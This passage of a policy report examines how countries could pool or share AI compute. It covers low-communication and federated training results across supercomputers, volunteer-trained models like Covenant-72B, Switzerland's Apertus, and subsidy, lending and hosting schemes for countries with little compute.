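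With this method, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them may produce a worse model than training a single one on all the data. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports the perplexity of a small language model trained at two sites. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. It was 34.1 with an exchange after every step, 35.4 with one every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512.

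Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues, so the chips no longer have to stop for transfers. With 24 fragments, each transfer for the example model would be 83 gigabytes and take 6.7 seconds, which is less than one training step. The total traffic per round is the same.

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. This matters for very large clusters, where chips fail often. If each chip fails once a year, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations in which a system of that size did useful work 88% of the time when divided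 into eight groups, compared with 58% for conventional training that can drop broken sections.

Countries would probably bring different chips, and the same paper tested a run that combined two generations of Google's chips. When every group waited for the slowest, the system was busy only 84% of the time. Not waiting at all kept it fully busy but cut the average score on text tests from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding a short grace period for slower groups raised the score to 55.3, with no idle time.

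### The loss in quality

Google's results suggest that the loss in performance can be close to zero. Models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well with Decoupled DiLoCo as with conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. But Google owned all the chips and ran the same software everywhere.

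The test closest to what governments have in mind had much worse results. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, 2026) trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters on three public supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. The three-site run reached a perplexity of 34.7, worse than the 28.2 that Snellius alone reached in the same number of steps. A run on Snellius and LUMI reached 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, compared with under six for Snellius alone.

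Some of this gap may come from the settings, since a higher learning rate by itself improved the single-site result to 24.5. The model was also tiny, and Google's researchers find that DiLoCo compares better with conventional training as models grow. Still, adding a second supercomputer made training slower and the result worse. Palanciyan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method to researchers who have small allocations at several centres but not enough at any one for a full run.

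The network figures are more worrying for a large project. Each message was only about 1.4 gigabytes, yet in a test with two groups of chips at LUMI, sending and receiving took around 95 seconds. At that effective speed of about 0.24 gigabits per second, the 10^12-parameter model would need about 37 hours for each exchange. A fast cable between two supercomputers doesn't help if the programs at either end can't use its full capacity. Sending the parameters as one continuous file instead of 310 separate pieces cut the overhead of each round by only 8%.

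The system coped well with sites joining and leaving. A coordinator assigned each site a small block of data at a time, and when a site disappeared, only its current block went back into the pool. Across four departures, no data went missing and no site trained on the same block twice. Frontier and LUMI eventually dropped out, and Snellius finished the run alone.

### The largest models so far

Companies and volunteer networks have carried out most of the large training runs over ordinary links. The compute figures in the table are estimates based on six operations per parameter per token.

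| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest of these training runs. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They repeatedly trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time. Each exchange took more than eight minutes for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model.

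Compression cut the traffic 146-fold. Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and kept the rest to add to the next round. Even so, a participant had to download up to 40 gigabytes per round. At the reported limit of 500 megabits per second, that would take over ten minutes, so the limit was probably meant to be in megabytes. If so, participants needed about 4 gigabits per second, which is more than most homes have but easy for a data centre to provide.

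Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's older Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers, so a large parameter count alone is weak evidence that a model is capable. The same caution applies to the company 0G Labs (2026), which says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit links in July 2025. It began retraining the model publicly in March 2026 and has promised to release the result.

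These runs are small by the standards of national centres. Covenant-72B used the equivalent of about 400 H100s, and JUPITER alone could do the same computation in 14 hours. The methods might work just as well with thousands of chips at each site, but nobody has publicly shown this for a model near the frontier.

Two ideas from the volunteer networks could help governments that don't fully trust one another. Covenant's software tests participants' updates on a sample of data and rejects those that seem useless or dishonest, which would make sabotage by a partner harder. In the training of Pluralis-8B, each participant held only some of the model's layers, so none had all the parameters (*Agora*, 2026). Under this arrangement, a country couldn't steal or leak the model, but it also couldn't run it without the others. Training Pluralis-8B, a fairly small model, took 330 contributors 40 days.

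### Dedicated fibre

Large companies, by contrast, link their sites because they can't get enough power in one place. They can also afford to build the network they need. The industry calls this "scale-across" networking, and Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

In July 2026, DriveNets (2026), which sells such networks, announced a link between two clusters of H200 chips 84 km apart. It carries 111 terabits per second, about 1,100 times as much as the link in the example, with a delay of 0.9 milliseconds. The 2 terabytes would cross in about 0.14 seconds, so the two sites could exchange updates after every step and train as if they were one, without drift or loss of quality.

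A similar link between, say, France and Germany would be physically possible. The delay would be a few milliseconds longer, which hardly matters for one exchange every 9 seconds. But somebody would have to pay for the link, and public supercomputers have problems that fibre doesn't solve. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls and incompatible software that no single operator controls. Jobs also have to queue. A company can reserve both of its sites, but a public supercomputer runs jobs when its scheduler finds room for them, so the machine in Finland may be ready two days before the one in Spain.

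### Federated learning and the French-British project

Federated learning uses almost the same procedure as DiLoCo, but to train on data that can't leave the site that holds it, perhaps because it consists of medical records or state secrets. The sites share the model's parameters instead. Each site trains only on its own data, so the copies of the model tend to diverge more than they do when sites merely pool chips and can split the data among themselves at random.

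American national laboratories have gone further than other public centres in training one model across several sites. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that three nuclear weapons laboratories further trained Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters on scientific papers, then used the system on proprietary data. In another project, researchers used four supercomputers to adapt a 7-billion-parameter model to chemistry, with a different set of tasks at each site. The shared model did better than the models each site trained alone. That test used reserved time on more than 1,700 chips. In a smaller test without reserved time, waiting in the normal queues could take up most of the time.

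An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the updates, so data can leak even when they are kept local. Kotevska and colleagues therefore recommend checking what a model might reveal before sharing it. They also find that federations fail more often because of contracts and incentives than because of technology.

France's national computing agency, GENCI, and the University of Bristol are working on distributed and federated training. They want national centres to contribute to a shared training run while each keeps control of its own data and machines. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* presents the project as a sign that international cooperation already works, but describes the project's research in the future tense. GENCI and Bristol don't seem to have published any results as of early December 2026.

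The hardware would be enough for a useful test. Bristol's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips comparable to H100s, and the French machine Jean Zay has about 1,500. If they worked together without losing efficiency, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in two weeks, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than a year.

EuroHPC gave another European project 32,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5 (about 128,000 chip-hours), according to EuroHPC JU's *Cross-Facility Federated Learning*. That is nearly enough to train a model like EuroLLM-9B. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Training of a 32B-Parameter LLM Across Heterogeneous European HPCs* describes a plan to link LUMI with the University of Turin.

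### Apertus: trained in one country, served from several

Switzerland avoided the problems of training across countries by training its model, Apertus, at a single site, on the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus on 2 September 2025 (Swisscom, 2025) in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The larger version took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 13 times as much as Covenant-72B and almost twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. They published the parameters, the training data and the code.

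International partners provided computing to run the model after it was trained. Running a popular chatbot takes chips every day, and the Swiss centre must also serve scientists. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-commercial service, gathers computing time from partners and offers the model to the public. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* reports an allocation of over 115,000 chip-hours for September 2025, on 20 clusters in at least five countries. The partners included public centres in Singapore and Australia as well as Amazon.

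Twenty clusters with eight chips each, the number in one ordinary server, would have 160 chips in total. Running continuously, these could produce 14 million answers a day if each answer took one chip-second. The clusters don't need to exchange data with each other. Each needs one copy of the model, about 140 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. If a partner leaves, the service can send that partner's users to the other clusters.

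This is so easy only because Apertus is public and nobody has to guard the copies. Partners can also take back the computers they lend, and some of them are American companies. But the training didn't depend on them, whereas the American institute Ai2, which builds similarly open models, relies on Google and Nvidia for compute, as Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* points out.

The Swiss team has since released Apertus 1.5 (EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*), again trained on Alps. Current AI, an international project to build a public alternative to commercial AI, chose Apertus for a prototype chatbot that its contributors built in seven weeks, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. So other countries are getting some use from Swiss training compute they did not contribute to.

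### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

The Trillion Parameter Consortium brings together supercomputing centres and laboratories from many countries, including the United States, to develop and use very large models for science and engineering. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* says that members pool expertise and infrastructure, but doesn't name a model they have trained together. Kotevska and colleagues want the consortium to set up a working group on federated training to agree on matters such as common data formats and ways to check for leaks, so that each pair of centres wouldn't have to solve the same problems again.

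### Fast links or turns

| Form of sharing | What crosses the border | Link needed |
|---|---|---|
| One run, exchange after every step | The whole model's updates every few seconds | Dedicated fibre, tens of terabits per second |
| One run with DiLoCo or a successor | Updates every few minutes or hours, often compressed | A few gigabits to 100 gigabits per second |
| Federated learning | The same, but never the data | The same |
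| Handing a run from one centre to the next | One saved copy per handover | Ordinary |
| Separate experiments | Code and results | Ordinary |
| Inference | One copy of the finished model | Ordinary |

In the first three rows, the machines also have to be free at the same time. In the last three, the participants only have to agree on who uses which computer and when. A handover would be quite easy even for the 10^12-parameter model. A saved copy, including the extra values that the training software keeps for each parameter, would be about 14 terabytes and would take 19 minutes to send over the 100-gigabit link.

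The final training run seems to be only a small part of research compute, so a joint laboratory could do it on the largest single machine available and spread the experiments and inference over the other participants' machines. This would be simpler than splitting the final run across countries and would need no special network.

Taking turns makes other users wait. The 10^26 FLOP example would fill JUPITER for four months, and German users would have to agree to that. Linking JUPITER to a second machine of the same size could cut the run to about two months, but scientists in both countries would then have to wait, and the run would use at least as many chip-hours.

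## Countries with little compute of their own

Switzerland could train Apertus because it had a supercomputer big enough for the job, which most countries lack. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could still train a model of their own. It concludes that either country could complete a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, for $8 million to $14 million with H100s.

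### The Brazil and Mexico study

The study compares H100s with Nvidia's older A100s, which are easier to find second-hand, and a 90-day run with a 150-day one. The chip counts, power and energy in the table are calculated from the study's formulas, and the costs are the ones it reports.

| Set-up | Chips | Power | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 350 | 0.41 MW | 0.9 GWh | $14 million |
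| H100, 150 days | 210 | 0.25 MW | 0.9 GWh | $8 million |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | 1.5 MW | 3.3 GWh | $33 million |
| A100, 150 days | 1,340 | 0.9 MW | 3.3 GWh | $20 million |

A longer run needs fewer chips but the same energy, and electricity never costs more than $360,000. Malagon and colleagues therefore recommend that governments short of chips train for longer. In places the study lists only 0.3 GWh for the 150-day H100 run, which contradicts its own formula.

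All four set-ups fit within a budget of $52 million (based on the first-year investment in a Mexican internet access programme), a power limit of 10 MW and an American export cap of 50,000 chips. Only the 90-day A100 cluster exceeds 1 MW, the level at which a university or industrial park may need permits and new equipment.

The study's cost estimates are probably too low. It assumes that chips average 55% of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, about three times what DeepSeek's chips achieved. At DeepSeek's speed, the 90-day run would need about 1,100 H100s and cost $49 million. Brazil's 16% import duty, which seems to be missing from the study's cost table, would raise that to $56 million, which is over budget. The 150-day run would cost about $34 million in Brazil, so the advice to train for longer becomes more important. None of these figures includes staff, data or failed experiments.

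The United States has dropped its 50,000-chip cap, but since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil. The finding that export controls don't matter is therefore out of date for Brazil. The licence requirement doesn't apply to Mexico.

The resulting model would be far from the frontier, since GPT-6 Astra reportedly took about 300 times as much compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, better methods would take more than three years to make up the difference. Malagon and colleagues aim for a model that is good enough for schools, legal work and public administration, and note that DeepSeek-V3 scored within about ten percentage points of GPT-4o. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because a ministry can download Kimi K3 for free. A national model would need some other advantage, such as better Portuguese or training data that officials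 can inspect.

### Where the AI hubs are

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), University of Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu mapped the AI chips that anyone can rent. They checked the websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and noted which chips each company offers in each "cloud region", a cluster of large linked data centres.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries (32 according to The Decoder), and only 24 of the countries had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Oxford researchers had earlier counted 30 countries and called places with no AI chips to rent "compute deserts", TIME reported.

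American companies run 87 of the hubs, but the United States has only 26 on its territory, so at least 61 of the 87 are abroad. China has 22 hubs and the EU has 27, but European companies run only six. Hawkins and colleagues add a third level, the nationality of the chip designer, and at this level almost every country depends on Nvidia.

The method shows whether a type of chip is available in a region, but not how many. A region with one server of H100s counts the same as one with 100,000 chips. The method also leaves out local companies and public supercomputers. The OECD has since automated it and split regions into smaller zones, but its data have the same gap. Counting data centres doesn't show how much computing power a country has either. Brazil has 197, according to La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*, but only about 0.2% of the world's computing power,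 according to a figure quoted at a 2025 internet governance forum.

### Ways of sharing compute

| Scheme | Who pays | Who decides on access | Compute delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Compute Initiative | University of Cape Town, Mozilla and partners still to be found | Under discussion | None yet |
| Cassava, a private African network | Investors, then customers | The company | 12,000 chips being installed |
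| International Computation and AI Network | Presumably the public owners of the supercomputers | Presumably its founding members | Pilot projects, no published total |
| Development bank loans | The borrower, at lower interest | The data centre's operator | No clear public total |
| IndiaAI Mission | The government and users | The government | Over 38,000 chips on offer, probably lightly used |
| UN Global Fund on AI | Donors, if they agree | Not settled | None |

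**Regional facilities.** The African Compute Initiative aims to build a shared cluster for researchers across the continent. It held its first workshop in May 2026 and is still working out what to build and who should get time on it. The statistician Georgina Rakotonirainy listed several kinds of fairness that can conflict, including equal waiting times, equal access for every institution and priority for underrepresented groups (quoted in Thwani, 2026, *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*). For instance, if a large university and a small college each get 1,000 hours, the university's researchers get less time per person.

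In a survey of 67 research institutions in 28 African countries, the Science for Africa Foundation found that more than 83% would like to join a shared computing network. But Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026) warn that strict national data laws make such cooperation difficult. For example, a hospital may not be allowed to send its records to a computing cluster in a neighbouring country.

Private investment has moved faster. Cassava Technologies is installing 12,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The average of 2,400 per country is slightly more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3. Nvidia had previously estimated that all of Africa had about 80 of its chips, according to Computer Weekly's *AI's next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*. But Cassava needs paying customers, and Manouan and colleagues list unsuitable payment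 systems and unstable exchange rates among the reasons African researchers struggle to rent cloud computing.

**Time on foreign supercomputers.** Switzerland's foreign ministry, several European research centres and the network Data Science Africa founded the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) to give projects in poorer countries access to existing supercomputers, such as Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland (ETH Zurich, 2024). The pilot projects include weather forecasts for African farmers and a phone app that detects plant diseases, according to CSC's *The International Computation and AI Network*. ICAIN planned to be fully running by early 2025 but doesn't seem to have published how many chip-hours it has given out.

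Even a small share of a large machine would help a lot. One per cent of JUPITER's time is 2.1 million chip-hours a year, three-quarters of the amount used for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. The owner can take the time back when its own scientists need it.

A development bank could help most by lending at low interest rates. In the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) estimates that a local operator in a developing country pays an extra $0.29 per chip-hour if its capital costs ten percentage points more than a large cloud company's. That is plausible, because a chip and its share of the building tie up $25,000, and ten per cent of that is $2,500 a year, or $0.29 an hour. In some places, a loan that closed half the gap would save more than free electricity would. The risk for the borrower is owing dollars for chips that lose value within a few years.

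**India's subsidised pool.** India has gone furthest. Instead of buying chips, its government pays part of the bill when users rent them from private cloud companies through a public portal. Users pay about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) per chip-hour. By March 2026 the pool had 38,231 chips and the government had approved 190 projects, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Developers of foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, get their compute free, while other users get 40% off (Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*). The government chose 12 start-ups for free compute from over 500 proposals, PIB reports.

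The number of chips on offer is a poor guide to how much they are used. Outlook Business reported that ₹1.12 billion (about $12 million) in subsidies had been paid when the pool had some 34,000 chips. If ₹65 per chip-hour is the price after the 40% discount, the full price is about ₹108, and the subsidies covered between 10 million and 26 million chip-hours, while the pool could supply nearly 300 million a year. Payments may lag behind use, but most of the capacity probably went to other customers or stood idle. Still, 10 million chip-hours is enough for more than three training runs like DeepSeek-V3's.

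Users have complained about things other than price. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports that leases end after seven days, which can interrupt a training job, and that many of the chips suit inference better than training. Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research company fears that a first-come, first-served system would favour institutions good at writing applications.

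In February 2026 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, he asked for better access for the billions of people without AI (allAfrica, *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The $3 billion is a target, and is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average month of the third quarter. A quarter of it would rent about 28,500 H100s for one year at $3 an hour each.

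An older idea is to buy compute jointly, as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio proposed this at the 2025 forum, with separate groups to raise the money, choose what to buy and share it out (Digital Watch, *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, 2025). Large orders normally bring lower prices, but OpenAI's representative pointed out there that chip sellers already have more customers than they can serve. A group of poor countries would also be a small buyer next to Microsoft. The only new money Digital Watch mentions is $10 million from Canadian and British agencies for a compute network. All of it would pay for about 380 H100s for a year, at $3 an hour each.

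### Could Kyrgyzstan sell compute?

Some poor countries have cheap electricity and could host data centres for others, as the Gulf states hope to do. Lokshin modelled this trade in compute for 85 countries. The model calculates what an hour of compute costs to produce in each country, correcting for subsidised electricity prices. It then adds a cost for the delay in reaching the customer and a premium for how little the customer trusts the host. Customers buy from the country with the lowest total among those with capacity.

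Kyrgyzstan, which gets most of its electricity from hydropower, is the cheapest producer in the model, but it has only 5 MW of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil have middling costs but attract far more investment.

Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of compute and sells at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Suppose an hour of compute costs $2.00 at home and $1.70 in Kyrgyzstan. If the buyer adds 20% for the risk of weak data protection or a sudden change in the law, the Kyrgyz hour effectively costs $2.04, and the buyer chooses the domestic provider. In the model, distrust among buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all the export potential of developing countries.

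For a 100 MW site with about 71,000 H100s, the figures look like this:

| Item | Per chip-hour | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest electricity saving among the 20 cheapest producers | about $0.07 | $44 million |
| Extra cost of local financing | $0.29 | $180 million |
| Electricity sales at 4 cents per kWh | $0.06 | $35 million |
| Rent at $3 an hour, with 70% of hours sold | $2.10 | $1.3 billion |

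A foreign owner with cheap capital would avoid the financing cost but keep most of the rent. Kyrgyzstan would then get $35 million from electricity, plus taxes and a fairly small number of jobs. It could also ask for part of the compute. Five per cent would be about 3,600 chips, several times the number needed in the Brazil and Mexico study.

The main risk is an electricity shortage in winter, when the rivers that supply hydropower run low and people need heating. Kyrgyzstan has had to import electricity in recent years. A data centre that runs all year would make the shortage worse unless its contract allowed the grid operator to cut its power. The country might also pay for a power line to a site whose owner later leaves, or the US government might refuse to license replacement chips.

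Hosting can still succeed despite these obstacles. Lokshin mentions a $4 billion project in Armenia with 50,000 chips. But a host probably gains less from cutting its electricity price further than from reliable courts, enforceable data laws and a power contract that stays in force when the government changes.

### Inference, skills and data

Many people who work on access think poorer countries should worry less about training. Open-weight models are free, and few start-ups want to build their own. In India, more than 60% of the start-ups asking for chips want them for inference, according to a consultant quoted by Singh. Training still uses about 80% of the chip hours, because a few training jobs are very large.

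Running a model for a whole country can take more chips than training it. If each of Brazil's roughly 213 million people asked a chatbot five questions a day, and each answer took one second of an H100's time, the country would need about 12,000 chips running constantly, and more at busy hours. That is at least ten times as many as it would need to train the model. Unlike with the training chips, Brazil could add these gradually or rent them abroad, though renting would leave it exposed to orders like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

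The case for spending on data and skills is stronger. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) notes that people may still be unable to use an open model if they lack the data, computers and expertise. Subbarao told Singh that even 50,000 H100 chips wouldn't make up for a lack of text in Indian languages. Yet governments mostly buy computers. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59% of the state-backed AI projects are for infrastructure and only 9% are for data.

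Good data also stay useful longer than a computing cluster does. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a cluster's share of the total falls by about 90% in two years, while a well-checked collection of Hausa or Quechua texts can improve every model released in that time.

Engineers learn to train models by training them, and adapting an open model to a language such as Quechua is a small training job that needs suitable chips. A few hundred H100s and good staff would be enough for both teaching and adaptation. Training a model from scratch is harder to justify unless several countries share a language and split the cost, as those in Spanish-speaking Latin America could.
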